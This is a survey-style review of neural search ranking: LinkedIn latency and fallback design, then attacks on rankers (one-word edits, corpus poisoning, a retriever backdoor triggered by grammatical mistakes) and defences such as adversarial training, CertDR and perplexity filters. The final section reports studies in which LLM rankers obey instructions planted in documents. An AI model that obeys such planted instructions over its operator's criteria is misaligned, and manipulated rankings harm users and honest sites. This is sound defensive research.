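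The difference in people search should not all be credited to keyword matching. *Deep Natural Language Processing for LinkedIn Search* (2021), a longer version of the paper, explains that many of the handcrafted features there describe social connections and past clicks. Removing them also removes information about which of several people with the same name the searcher already knows. The professor example is more direct evidence for keyword matching, but it comes without figures.

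In live tests, the combined ranker raised the share of searches for people that led to a click on one of the top five results by 1.13%. In the help centre, the share of users who clicked an article and didn't search there again that day rose by 15%.

Another model, which suggested related queries, learned from 300 million pairs of queries that users had typed one after the other. Some users had broadened their search, for example from "research scientist" to "scientist", and from these pairs the model learned to mostly just delete words. Deleting words easily produces a probable query because the remaining words are already in the input. Guo and colleagues removed the pairs in which users had broadened their search from the training data.

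The repaired model's MRR@10 was 11.1% higher than that of the old method, which counted how often users moved from one query to another. Job applications rose by 1.0% in the live test. The comparison is with the old method, so it doesn't show how much the repair contributed. Dropping a word can also help, as it did for Taobao's LEAPS.

LinkedIn tested a neural model for identifying names and job titles in queries but didn't launch it. The model did no better than LinkedIn's existing word lists, which were drawn from 600 million member profiles. It also tended to treat "linkedin facebook" as a single company, because few training queries named two companies.

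### Ranking within a few hundred milliseconds

Guo and colleagues call latency the biggest challenge. A search usually has to finish within several hundred milliseconds. They measured latency at the 99th percentile (the time within which 99% of requests finish), which reflects slow requests that an average would hide.

Hybrid retrieval makes slow requests more common, even when both methods run in parallel, because the engine has to wait for the slower one. If each method misses a deadline for 1% of queries, independently of the other, nearly 2% of hybrid searches miss it. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the 99th-percentile latency was 0.53 milliseconds for BM25, 0.63 for the dense retriever and 0.85 for the two together.

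Adding a reranker takes far more time than adding a second retriever. On a workstation without a separate graphics card, Chauhan and Agarwal measured about 1 to 4 milliseconds for a BM25 search, usually 5 to 7 milliseconds for computing a query vector, and less than 0.1 milliseconds for merging the lists. Their reranker, a cross-encoder, took about 1.6 seconds to score 30 documents.

**Two-pass ranking** saves time by giving the neural model fewer documents. In LinkedIn's people search, where a single server may have thousands of profiles to rank, a light model without the neural text component scores all of them and passes the best few hundred to the full model. This added 21 milliseconds to 99th-percentile latency, compared with 55 for running the full model on every profile. Live relevance measures showed no significant difference, and the full model usually gave the discarded profiles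 very low scores too. Still, the first pass can discard a profile that matches the query only in meaning.

Storing document vectors in advance can speed up both rankers and dense retrievers. LinkedIn did this for the 2,700 articles in its help centre, where the neural ranker added 25 milliseconds of latency. A larger BERT-type model later raised that to 44 milliseconds. Vectors for LinkedIn's 600 million profiles would have taken a lot of space, and LinkedIn would have had to recompute them each time a member edited a profile.

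Some work can also run in parallel with ranking. The query-suggestion model had more than 100 milliseconds to finish because the results page took that long to prepare.

### LLM-based ranking in service

LinkedIn's newer search for jobs and people relies much more on language models. Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search At LinkedIn*, describe three main steps:

- A query-understanding layer identifies attributes such as location, rewrites the query and chooses the type of search.
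- Graphics processors (GPUs) compare the query's vector with every stored vector that passes the filters, without the shortcuts of an approximate index.
- A language model with 0.6 billion parameters reranks the top 250 results, predicting both relevance and what the user will do.

*Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) reports that job search needs the capacity to score 3.15 million items per second. Even a small language model is too slow for this if it has to read whole job descriptions, which can exceed 2,000 tokens.

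*MixLM* (Li, He et al., 2025) solved this by extending stored vectors to an LLM ranker. A language model compresses each job description in advance into one or a few vectors. The ranker's input is the query text followed by these vectors in place of the description. The query's tokens can still interact with the job's content inside the model, as they do in a cross-encoder. The last column of the table is calculated from the required capacity.

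| What the ranker reads about each job | nDCG@10 | Items per second per GPU | GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.9432 | 290 | about 10,900 |
| Summary | 0.9218 | 2,200 | about 1,400 |
| Stored vectors (MixLM) | 0.9239 | 22,000 | about 140 |

MixLM scores 0.019 lower on nDCG@10 than ranking with the full text, but it scores slightly higher than ranking with a summary and is ten times as fast. In a live test, daily active users rose by 0.47%. The paper attributes this increase to the LLM-based search that MixLM made practical, so it can't be credited to the compression method alone.

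Results from the new system also confirm part of the 2021 result. A larger language model did not make up for missing information about the person searching. LinkedIn trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to predict clicks on jobs, using only the query and the job. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a clicked job above an unclicked one, was 0.607, compared with 0.649 for the older ranker, which used engineered features. Adding the member's profile and recent activity, along with better training, raised the language model's AUROC to 0.677.

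Other operators have used language models at different points in the pipeline:

- **Beside a dense retriever.** *PROSPER* (2026) describes an LLM that produces word weights for product search, much as SPLADE does, in parallel with an existing dense retriever. For 80 million products, its index takes 93 GB and a search about 20 milliseconds, compared with 152 GB and 10 milliseconds for the dense retriever. In a one-month live test, the conversion rate rose by 0.36%.
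- **Before anyone searches.** Apple's App Store used an LLM to label training data for its ranker, according to *Scaling Search Relevance* (2026). The share of searches that led to a download rose by 0.24%, with the largest gains on tail queries, for which there are few clicks to learn from. Labelling in advance adds no LLM call to a search.
- **At the end of the pipeline.** In *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026), an LLM ranker raised click-through by 5.3% in a test from April 7 to May 8, 2026, but added an average of 4.2 seconds to each response. The property service in question answers through a chat, where users may accept such a wait. It is about ten times the whole time limit of an ordinary search.

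These live gains come from different products and use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods. None of them measures robustness alone either, although the App Store's gains on tail queries come closest.

### Falling back to a cheaper ranker

An engine needs a fallback for when the neural ranker doesn't finish in time. With two-pass ranking, the simplest fallback is to return the first-pass order, which already exists. If a dense retriever doesn't respond, an engine that uses RRF can merge the lists it has, which leaves BM25's order unchanged.

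Occasional fallbacks lower average ranking quality only slightly. On FiQA, the cross-encoder raised the dense retriever's nDCG@10 from 0.385 to 0.426. If 2% of searches timed out at random and kept the dense retriever's order, the average would be 0.425. Falling back to BM25 would give those users worse results, because it scores 0.236.

Real timeouts are unlikely to be random. Long queries take longer to process. On ArguAna, where each query is a whole argument, computing a query vector took 19 milliseconds, about three times as long as on most of the other datasets. Timeouts also tend to cluster when traffic is heavy, so many users may get the faster fallback ranking at once.

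A ranker may also have scored only some of the candidates when time runs out. The engine shouldn't sort the ranker's scores together with first-pass scores, because they are on different scales. It can discard the partial results, or have the ranker score candidates in first-pass order and leave the unscored documents below the scored ones.

Falling back when the neural ranking seems unreliable is harder, because the engine has to detect a bad ranking without relevance labels. Chauhan and Agarwal studied a related problem by training a classifier to choose between the dense retriever alone and the weighted sum. It used 17 signals that take little computation, such as the gap between the dense retriever's top two scores. When they trained it on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, it never beat using the weighted sum for every query, and on two datasets it did measurably worse.

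The signals related to harm differently across datasets. When the first dense result had a large lead, merging was less likely to do harm on four datasets but more likely to on TREC-COVID. Training and testing the classifier on the same dataset didn't produce a useful gain either. A better classifier may exist, but an operator who sets a confidence threshold should first check, on labelled queries from its own traffic, that low confidence goes with bad results. A timeout doesn't need this check because the engine can measure it directly.

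## Documents altered to change their rank

Some people deliberately alter documents to raise their search rank, because a high position is worth money. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites click-through rates of 36.4% for the first search result, 12.5% for the second and 2.2% for the tenth. At those rates, a shop whose page moves from tenth place to first gets more than sixteen times as many clicks.

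Many website owners try to raise their rank by improving their pages within the search engine's rules. Liu and colleagues' survey calls this "white-hat" optimisation, as distinct from "black-hat" optimisation, which exploits weaknesses in the engine. Spam policies such as Google's forbid black-hat optimisation. Traditional search spam stuffs pages with popular search terms or manipulates links, and simple word statistics catch most of the stuffed pages. Neural rankers also respond to much smaller edits, which those statistics can miss.

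### What an attacker can edit, see and query

A threat model describes what an attacker can do. In the usual one for search, the attacker can edit their own documents or add new ones, but can't change the ranking model, the user's query or anybody else's pages. Some experiments also lower the rank of a good document, which is less realistic because the attacker would need to edit a competitor's page, although wikis and hacked sites make that possible.

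In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each change to a document affects its score. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit queries and look at the results. With enough results, the attacker can train a surrogate, a model that imitates the engine's ranking, and use it to design documents, hoping they also work on the original. Liu and colleagues point out that ranked lists provide plenty of training data for the surrogate.

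The attacker usually wants to keep the document's meaning, because a page that no longer describes its product won't sell it. The survey therefore defines the attack as maximising both the document's rank and its similarity to the original text, with a constant that sets how much similarity counts.

A rarer kind of attack happens during training. Liu and colleagues describe one in which the retriever works normally on ordinary queries but returns planted passages when a query contains a grammatical mistake. An operator who tested the retriever only on grammatically correct queries would not notice the attack.

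### Why a small edit can change a score

A neural ranker learns whatever patterns distinguish relevant from irrelevant documents in its training data. Some of these patterns have little to do with usefulness, so editing a document to include one can raise its score without improving the document.

The attacker also has many edits to choose from. If ten words in a passage have four synonyms each, the passage has 5¹⁰ versions, or nearly ten million, with roughly the same meaning. The model scores these versions somewhat differently, and the attacker needs only one with an unusually high score. Neighbouring documents in a ranked list often have nearly equal scores, so a small increase in score can move a document up several places.

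Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, measured how far a few added words could move a document in the ranking. They had full access to a BERT cross-encoder and used lists of 100 candidates. On MS MARCO passages, three added words were enough, on average, to lift a passage from below rank 50 into the top three. Three other words pushed passages from the top 50 down to rank 94 or lower. Randomly chosen words had much less effect. Edits at the start of a document moved it furthest, which suggests the model gives extra weight to opening words.

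About half of the words that raised a document's rank came from the query, and those would raise its BM25 score too. Other words had no obvious connection with the query. "Tornadoes" and "hurricane" raised documents for many unrelated queries, while "acceptable" lowered them. Wang and colleagues suspect biases from BERT's pretraining or from the datasets, but they didn't establish the cause. They also acknowledge that their altered texts are less natural than those made with synonyms.

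### Changing a single word

Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, tested a smaller edit on two cross-encoders, one built on BERT and the other, monoT5, on Google's T5. They added or substituted one word close in meaning to the whole query. Two variants follow a fixed rule and need no access to the model, while the third uses the model's parameters to choose where the word goes. They compared these with PRADA, an earlier attack that replaces several words with synonyms, which they gave the same white-box access as the third variant.

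The table gives results for the 43 queries of one test set. An attack succeeds if the document rises by at least one place.

| Attack | BERT: success | BERT: average gain | monoT5: success | monoT5: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word added, fixed rule | 57% | 8 places | 57% | 9 places |
| One word substituted, fixed rule | 38% | 5 places | 54% | 7 places |
| One word added, white-box | 91% | 13 places | 65% | 12 places |
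| PRADA, white-box | 97% | 18 places | 70% | 12 places |

On a second set of 54 queries, the one-word attacks succeeded less often, and the lowest rate was 31%. Karmakar and colleagues conclude that even success rates of around 50% can be a practical risk. The two fixed-rule variants came close to that, averaging 47% over both models and both query sets. On monoT5, white-box access raised the success rate only eight or nine percentage points above that of the better fixed-rule variant, so keeping the model's parameters secret would not have protected it much.

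These success rates are easy to overrate because the study counts any rise in rank as a success and has no comparison with adding a random word, which would also raise some documents by a place or two. Adding a word related to the query can also raise a document's BM25 score, so part of the effect is ordinary keyword stuffing on a small scale.

The altered passages had an average similarity of 0.96 to 0.98 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. A language model computed this figure by comparing vectors. One misplaced word in a passage of more than fifty words barely changes the vector, though a reader might still stumble over the word. PRADA's passages, with about 4% to 14% of their words changed, had similarities of 0.85 to 0.89.

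Documents between ranks 40 and 80 were the most vulnerable. Karmakar and colleagues suggest that documents near the top already score close to the maximum, while those near the bottom are too far from the subject for one word to help. Few users look as far down as rank 40, but a change there can still matter if the engine passes its top results to a more accurate model. If it passes the top 50, a document that rises from rank 60 to 47 will be scored by that model when it otherwise would not have been, though the model may move it back down.

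### Planting documents for a dense retriever

An attack on a cross-encoder works only if the document is already among the candidates. Corpus poisoning attacks the earlier retrieval stage by adding documents that a dense retriever will return for irrelevant queries. Even a nonsensical text can have a vector close to a query's. Queries on similar subjects have similar vectors, so one planted document can be close to many of them.

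Li and colleagues tested this on the eight dense retrievers from their spelling experiments. They planted 10 or 50 documents of 50 tokens each in collections of millions of passages. Ten documents are about 0.0004% of the Natural Questions collection. The attack was white-box, so they could fit the documents to each retriever. They built the documents using training queries and tested them on different queries from the same dataset. The table gives the percentage of test queries for which at least one planted document reached the top 20.

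| Retriever | Natural Questions, 10 planted | Natural Questions, 50 | MS MARCO, 10 | MS MARCO, 50 | HotpotQA, 10 | HotpotQA, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78.8 | 94.8 | 49.0 | 89.3 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 22.7 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 11.0 |
| Linq | 4.5 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 15.6 | 43.8 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
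| ReasonIR | 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| DIVER | 10.6 | 20.7 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| ReasonEmbed | 5.4 | 11.9 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 8.7 | 24.1 |

Contriever's results are so bad largely because it compares vectors by inner product, which is the cosine of the angle between them multiplied by both their lengths. Suppose the query's vector has length 1. A relevant passage of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9, while a planted document of length 2 with a cosine of 0.5 scores 1.0 and ranks higher. A planted document with a very long vector can therefore outrank relevant passages for many queries without being close in angle to any of those queries. The other seven retrievers use cosine similarity, which ignores length.

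Li and colleagues conclude that the strongest LLM retrievers resist poisoning better than the smaller BERT-type models. The table supports this for GTE, ReasonIR and Qwen3, but the contrast looks larger than it is because of the results for Contriever, one of the two BERT-type models. The other, BGE-M3, did better than DIVER and ReasonEmbed on MS MARCO, and about as well as DIVER on Natural Questions with 50 planted documents. Linq did well on MS MARCO and badly on HotpotQA, so an operator can't rely on a result from one collection.

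Within the Qwen3 family, the larger retriever was more resistant to the attack. On HotpotQA with 50 planted documents, the attack succeeded for 25.1% of queries with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 11.0% with the 8-billion-parameter model. On MS MARCO, retrievers whose document vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions were more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.91 across seven models. This crowding was also associated with losses from misspellings.

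GTE's zeros are harder to interpret, because this attack failed for unknown reasons and a different one might work. The cause of GTE's stability when words are swapped is also unknown.

The low percentages for other models also don't mean that a particular query is safe, because the attack spread its documents over a whole dataset's questions. An attacker interested in one profitable query could aim every planted document at it. This is easier, and the experiment didn't measure it.

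### How much of this a real attacker could do

Most of these experiments give the attacker white-box access, which few people have to a commercial search engine. But anyone can download all eight retrievers in the poisoning study, so an operator who uses one unchanged in effect gives white-box access to any attacker who can find out or guess which model it is.

Documents built to attack one retriever almost never worked against another. Li and colleagues tried every pairing of the eight models, with 50 planted documents on each of three datasets, and the success rate was always below 1%, even when the target was Contriever. Attacks also didn't transfer between ReasonEmbed and the Qwen3 retriever, which use the same family of language models. The study didn't test a lightly retrained copy of a public retriever, where the result could differ because the copy may remain very similar to the original.

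Li and colleagues also left out surrogate models, because a poor imitation would make the target look safer than it is, and good imitations of large models take a lot of computation to train. Surrogates have worked against rerankers. PRADA was designed as a black-box attack that uses one, and in experiments by Wu and colleagues it raised the rank of 96.7% of attacked MS MARCO documents with an undefended BERT cross-encoder. That figure can't be compared directly with the figures below 1%, because raising a document by one place is much easier than getting a planted text into the top 20 of a whole collection.

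The text of the planted documents may reveal the attack, because it consists of word fragments in several languages and scripts that no user would mistake for an answer. Such documents wouldn't work as advertising, but they could still push useful results down or reach a model that writes answers from the retrieved text.

An attack also has to work against the rest of the pipeline. Liu and colleagues list attacks on retrieval and reranking together as an open problem, since most research attacks one stage at a time. A string of fragments that tops the dense retriever's list will probably do poorly in keyword matching. If BM25 doesn't retrieve it, reciprocal rank fusion penalises it heavily, and a reranker may then rank it low. Synonym swaps can also lower a document's keyword score if they replace words that match the query.

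Signals from outside the text limit the attacker further. LinkedIn's people search, for example, also uses social connections and past clicks, which editing a profile doesn't change. Liu and colleagues report that existing attacks also struggle to keep their advantage as the engine's ranking changes. These obstacles don't make manipulation impossible, but because of them, a 90% success rate against one isolated model overstates the danger to a complete search engine.

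### Training on the most damaging edits

An operator can add altered documents to a ranker's training data, much as earlier methods added misspelled queries. Wu and colleagues tested ordinary data augmentation by adding two randomly altered copies of each training document. With this training, the PRADA attack's success rate fell from 96.7% to 57.0% on documents and from 91.4% to 64.6% on the shorter passages.

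Random edits are usually milder than an attacker's. Adversarial training looks for the worst one instead:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over d′ in B(d) of L(q, d′; θ) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is the ranking loss, and B(d) is the set of edited versions of document d that the defence allows for, such as all those with up to a tenth of the words replaced by synonyms. The inner maximum represents the attack by selecting the version that damages the ranking most. The outer minimum then adjusts the model to handle that version. If an irrelevant document scores 2.0 and its three possible versions score 2.1, 2.4 and 3.5, random augmentation picks the most harmful one, which scores 3.5, only a third of the time, while adversarial training always picks it.

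Finding the worst of millions of versions is impractical, so adversarial training uses an attack algorithm to find a bad one. The trained model may resist that algorithm but still be vulnerable to a better one. Repeating this search at every training step is also slow, so Wu and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison.

Adversarial training can also lower quality on ordinary documents. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, analyse this trade-off by dividing a ranker's errors into two parts:

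robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of documents that the model ranks wrongly with no attack. The boundary error is the share that it ranks correctly but that an allowed edit could move across the boundary of their correct rank. The robust error is the sum of the two, so if a model ranks 30 documents in 100 wrongly and an attacker could displace another 20, it is 50%. Ordinary training reduces only the natural error.

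The boundary error is hard to minimise directly, because it requires every document's correct rank and most datasets label only a few documents per query. Liu and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the share of documents whose rank some allowed edit would change, whether or not that rank is correct. Their method, PIAT, reduces this larger quantity, which requires no relevance labels. Its loss is

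L = λ × L_nat + (1 − λ) × L_adv

L_nat is an ordinary ranking loss on labelled documents. L_adv measures how much the model's ranking changes when an attack alters some of the candidates. One version uses the KL divergence between the scores before and after the attack, as self-teaching does for clean and misspelled queries.

The constant λ sets the balance between ordinary training and stability under edits. With λ at 1, PIAT is ordinary training. With λ at 0, a model could reach a perfect loss by giving every document the same score, since no edit would change that score. Such a ranker would be stable but useless, like the extreme case of a model with a low drop rate. The evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from experiments, and the formula for robust error doesn't prove that improving one part must worsen the other.

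Liu and colleagues report that PIAT defended rankers on MS MARCO better than data augmentation and ordinary adversarial training did, while keeping ranking quality competitive. However, they trained and tested it on the same kind of attack, which replaces words with synonyms. Work on typo-aware training has the same weakness, because researchers mostly tested it on the kinds of error used in training. An attacker is more likely than someone making typos to switch to a kind of change that the training left out.

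### A guarantee against synonym swaps

Certified robustness requires a proof that no attack of a given kind can work, not just tests in which the attacks failed. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, a ranked list is certified if no document below position K can enter the top K, whichever of its words an attacker replaces with synonyms from a fixed table.

Checking every version of every document is impossible, so their method, CertDR, uses randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of a document, replaces words in each copy at random with close synonyms, and averages the ranker's scores over the copies. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the two words have many substitutes in common, so the random copies of the altered document largely coincide with those of the original. The average score therefore can't rise by much:

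averaged score after attack ≤ averaged score before attack + o

o = 1 − (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)

Each oᵢ is the smallest share of substitutes that word i has in common with any of its synonyms. Wu and colleagues let the attacker replace every word, the hardest case. The list is certified if the score at position K exceeds the score at K + 1 by more than the largest o of any document below K.

If a passage has 20 replaceable words and each oᵢ is 0.99, then o is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 0.18. On a scale from 0 to 1, the document in tenth place would have to score at least 0.18 more than the one in eleventh. With 100 replaceable words, the gap would have to be at least 0.63. Gaps that large are rare, particularly further down a list.

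Using BERT on 200 queries, Wu and colleagues could certify the top result for 15.5% of queries on MS MARCO documents and 14.0% on passages. For the top ten, the figures were 3.0% and 9.5%. BM25, smoothed in the same way, reached 1.5% and 2.5%.

Even for these lists, the guarantee covers only swaps from the synonym table, not added words, added phrases or newly planted documents. It also doesn't cover the order within the top K or first-stage retrieval. Because CertDR estimates the averages from 1,000 copies per document, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 95%.

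Smoothing also lowers ranking quality. On MS MARCO documents, the smoothed BERT ranker had an MRR@10 of 0.364, compared with 0.443 for the original, a loss of 18%. Without training on randomly altered documents, the smoothed ranker's score fell to 0.226. Scoring 1,000 copies of each of 100 candidates would require 100,000 model runs per query. At one millisecond per run, that would take 100 seconds, compared with a tenth of a second without smoothing.

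Wu and colleagues also report that PRADA's success rate on documents fell to 40.0% with CertDR, compared with 57.0% with augmentation. But the 40.0% covers only the certified lists, which came from six of the 200 queries (3.0%), while the augmented model was tested on every query. On passages, PRADA's success rate with CertDR was 57.4%, measured on about 30 queries. The successful attacks don't contradict the certificates, because any rise in rank counts as a success, even a move from rank 60 to 50 that leaves the document outside the top ten.

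### Detecting altered text and its false alarms

An engine can also look for altered documents before it ranks them. A common test uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens) )

If the model gives each token an average probability of 1 in 50 (as a geometric mean), the perplexity is 50. The engine rejects documents whose perplexity is above a threshold. The model processes each document only once, when the engine adds it to the index, so the check doesn't slow down searches.

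The perplexity test should easily catch the planted documents in Li and colleagues' study, because strings of fragments in mixed scripts are almost unpredictable. It is much less useful against a single added word. If a 56-token passage has a perplexity of 50, adding one token to which the language model gives a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity only to about 59, ignoring the effect on later tokens. Perplexity varies far more than that between ordinary documents.

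A threshold low enough to catch such a passage would also reject many unaltered ones. Product titles, tables of part numbers, program code and posts by people writing in a second language can all score as unnatural under a language model. Grammar checkers, which some researchers use for the same purpose, have a similar problem.

Classifiers trained on examples of attacks are better at detecting those types of attack than unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that detectors built on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, were up to 99.5% accurate but did poorly against attacks absent from their training data.

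Even a detector with 99.5% accuracy can raise many false alarms, because most documents are unaltered. Suppose that one document in 1,000 has been altered and the detector is right 99.5% of the time on both altered and unaltered documents. In a collection of a million documents, it flags 995 of the 1,000 altered ones and 4,995 unaltered ones, so 83% of the flagged documents are false alarms. Researchers therefore also count how many relevant documents a detector discards, which is more useful to an operator than accuracy.

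Removing every flagged document would also remove those 4,995 honest pages. The engine could instead lower the scores of flagged documents slightly or pass them to a slower check, including human review for pages that rank near the top for popular queries. Some disguises can be removed without a detector. Liu and colleagues describe attacks that use unusual character encodings, so that a word looks normal to a reader but the engine processes it as a different string. Converting equivalent characters to one standard form before indexing removes many of these disguises, with little risk to honest text.

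## Instructions in documents that language-model rankers obey

Word substitution and corpus poisoning change a document's score or vector. Prompt injection is a cruder attack that works on LLM rankers. The attacker writes an instruction into a document, and the model follows it as if it came from the operator. The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters or a search through thousands of synonyms.

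### Why a scoring model lacks this weakness

An LLM ranker receives the operator's instruction, the query and the candidate documents as a single sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for instructions. It has learned to follow instructions in text, and only its training gives it any tendency to treat some of that text as material to judge. In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) distinguish "boundary confusion", where the model fails to tell a document's content from instructions, from "priority confusion", where it abandons the operator's criteria when another instruction conflicts with them.

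Reading the query and document as one sequence only partly explains why LLM rankers obey instructions in documents, because cross-encoders do this too. An LLM ranker can also attempt almost any task that its input describes, whereas a cross-encoder can output only a relevance score. An instruction in a document may raise or lower that score, but it can't give the cross-encoder a different task.

How much one injected document can do depends on how the operator uses the model:

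- **Pairwise ranking** shows the model two documents and has it name the more relevant one. If the engine compares every pair among 100 candidates, each document takes part in 99 comparisons. An injection that works 95% of the time would win about 94 of them, enough for a place at or near the top.
- **Setwise ranking** shows the model a small set, such as four documents, and has it name the best. A sorting algorithm combines many such choices into a ranking. One successful injection beats three rivals at once.
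- **Listwise ranking** has the model write out the order of a whole list. With windows of twenty that move up by ten, a document at rank 100 has to finish in the upper half of eight windows in a row before it can compete for first place. But an injection that spoils the format of the answer can cost the engine the order of the whole window.

An LLM can also grade one document at a time. An injected instruction could still affect the grade, but the two main studies of these attacks didn't test this method.

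### How often the instructions worked

Qian and colleagues tested two kinds of injected instruction. The first replaces the ranking task with another, and the attacker must know which ranking method the engine uses. The second keeps the task but redefines relevance, and it works without that knowledge.

In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments for the SIGIR conference and added more models. Both studies used the web queries of TREC-DL 2019 and 2020, which have graded relevance labels. The researchers first ran each ranker on unaltered documents. They then added the instruction to a document that the model had not put first, and counted a success if the model now put it first. The table gives the reproduction's success rates on TREC-DL 2019, with the instruction at the end of the document. Each figure comes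 from up to 4,096 trials.

| Model | Pairwise, new task | Pairwise, new criterion | Setwise, new task | Setwise, new criterion | Listwise, new criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) | 4% | 3% | 6% | 5% | – |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 100% | 3% | 73% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 96% | 8% | 87% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 96% | 95% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 61% | 38% | 56% | 39% | 30% |
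| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 99% | 71% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The reproduction mostly agrees with the original, but some figures differ a lot. For Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, the redefined criterion worked in 27% of pairwise trials in 2025 and 8% in 2026, while its success rate in setwise trials rose from 62% to 84%. Yin and colleagues attribute such gaps to small differences in how the two groups ran the models. The table leaves out the replaced task in listwise ranking because the original attack text contained an error that often led to invalid answers. The researchers corrected the error, but the text then no longer matched what they used for the other methods.

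Larger models were generally more vulnerable, probably because they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. The trend is fairly regular for Gemma 3 but not for Qwen3, whose smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) followed the replaced task in 99.9% of pairwise trials. A low attack success rate can also mean that the model performs poorly even without an attack. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters followed the replaced task in only 16% of pairwise trials, but it often failed to give valid answers when reranking, and its nDCG@10 without any attack was 0.233, less than half of BM25's 0.506. A low drop rate can be misleading for the same reason.

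The position of the instruction made little difference in most pairwise tests, but in setwise ranking, placing it at the end of the document often raised the success rate by 10 to 20 percentage points. Qian and colleagues had suggested that position didn't matter.

Document length may also matter, since an instruction makes up more of a short document. Attacks worked best on DBpedia, whose encyclopedia entries average 50 words, and less well on the arguments in Touché-2020, which average 292. But length isn't the only factor, because attacks worked even less well on scientific abstracts averaging 214 words.

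**Flan-T5** is an exception to nearly all the findings above. It has an encoder, which reads the whole input in both directions, and a separate decoder that writes the answer, whereas the other models in the table read from left to right. Yin and colleagues think the encoder and Flan-T5's pretraining, which involved restoring missing stretches of text, make it robust. They didn't test either explanation, and Flan-T5 also differs from the newer models in how much training it had in following free-form instructions. It is a usable ranker, and without an attack Flan-T5-XL reached an nDCG@10 of 0.695, above Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters (0.673) and below the best model tested (0.746). It couldn't produce valid listwise answers, so an operator would have to use it for pairwise or setwise ranking.

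### What happened to the whole ranking

An attack's success rate includes cases in which one irrelevant document overtakes another, which users would hardly notice. Yin and colleagues therefore also put an instruction into every irrelevant-labelled document in BM25's top 100 results and had the models rerank those results using setwise ranking.

The attacks cut the average nDCG@10 of twelve models from 0.69 to 0.23. This average excludes the two Flan-T5 models, whose scores did not fall, and the smallest Gemma. Averaged over the attacks, all twelve models did worse than BM25's original order, so the operator would have got better results without the reranker. The models that ranked best on clean documents tended to lose the most. Llama 3.3 fell from 0.729 to 0.144, while Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters fell from 0.673 to 0.406.

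These figures come from a situation that a search engine is unlikely to face. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would have to know which candidates are irrelevant and be able to edit all of them. A seller can usually edit only its own pages, but getting one injected document into first place would still greatly benefit the seller and harm the user. If every other document moves down by one, a query whose only relevant document had ranked first drops from an nDCG@10 of 1 to 0.63.

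### Getting past the retriever

An injected instruction can't influence an LLM ranker that never receives the document. Most earlier attacks on recommendation systems avoided this problem by placing the altered document directly in the model's input. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks on a complete product-search pipeline. BM25 or a dense retriever found ten Amazon listings, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reranked them and then recommended three products from the top five.

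The researchers altered listings that the reranker had ranked tenth. In one test, they kept the ten candidates fixed, so the altered listing always reached the reranker. In the other, they put the altered listing back into the collection and reran the whole search. The table shows results averaged over the two retrievers.

| Attack | Fixed candidates: recommended | Full pipeline: retrieved | Full pipeline: in top five | Full pipeline: recommended |
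|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction (redefined relevance) | 43.5% | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| TAP, text refined by a language model | 56.8% | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% |
| CORE-review, likewise | 55.0% | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% |
| CORE-reason, likewise | 49.5% | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% |
| Three attacks computed from the model's parameters | 1–2% | 71–77% | 2–5% | 1–2% |

The fixed instruction, one of the two kinds that worked well on isolated rankers, lost about two-thirds of its effect in the full pipeline. The instruction is unrelated to the product, so it weakens the listing's match with the query, and four in ten altered listings dropped out of the retriever's top ten. These dropouts account for only part of the loss. With fixed candidates, 69% of the altered listings reached the top five. If those that survived retrieval had done equally well, 41% of all altered listings would have reached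 the top five in the full pipeline, but only 20.5% did.

The paper concludes that earlier work substantially overstated the threat. This is true of the fixed instruction, but the three attacks refined by a language model still got a product recommended in 40% to 54% of cases. Their text overlaps with the query, and the retriever scores such text higher, so CORE-reason did slightly better in the full pipeline than with fixed candidates. The three attacks computed from the model's parameters are weak evidence for the conclusion, because they rarely worked with fixed candidates either.

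An LLM reranker can also help the attacker. When the researchers kept the candidates fixed and passed all ten to the recommending model, adding the reranker raised the average success rate of the seven attacks by 16.5 percentage points.

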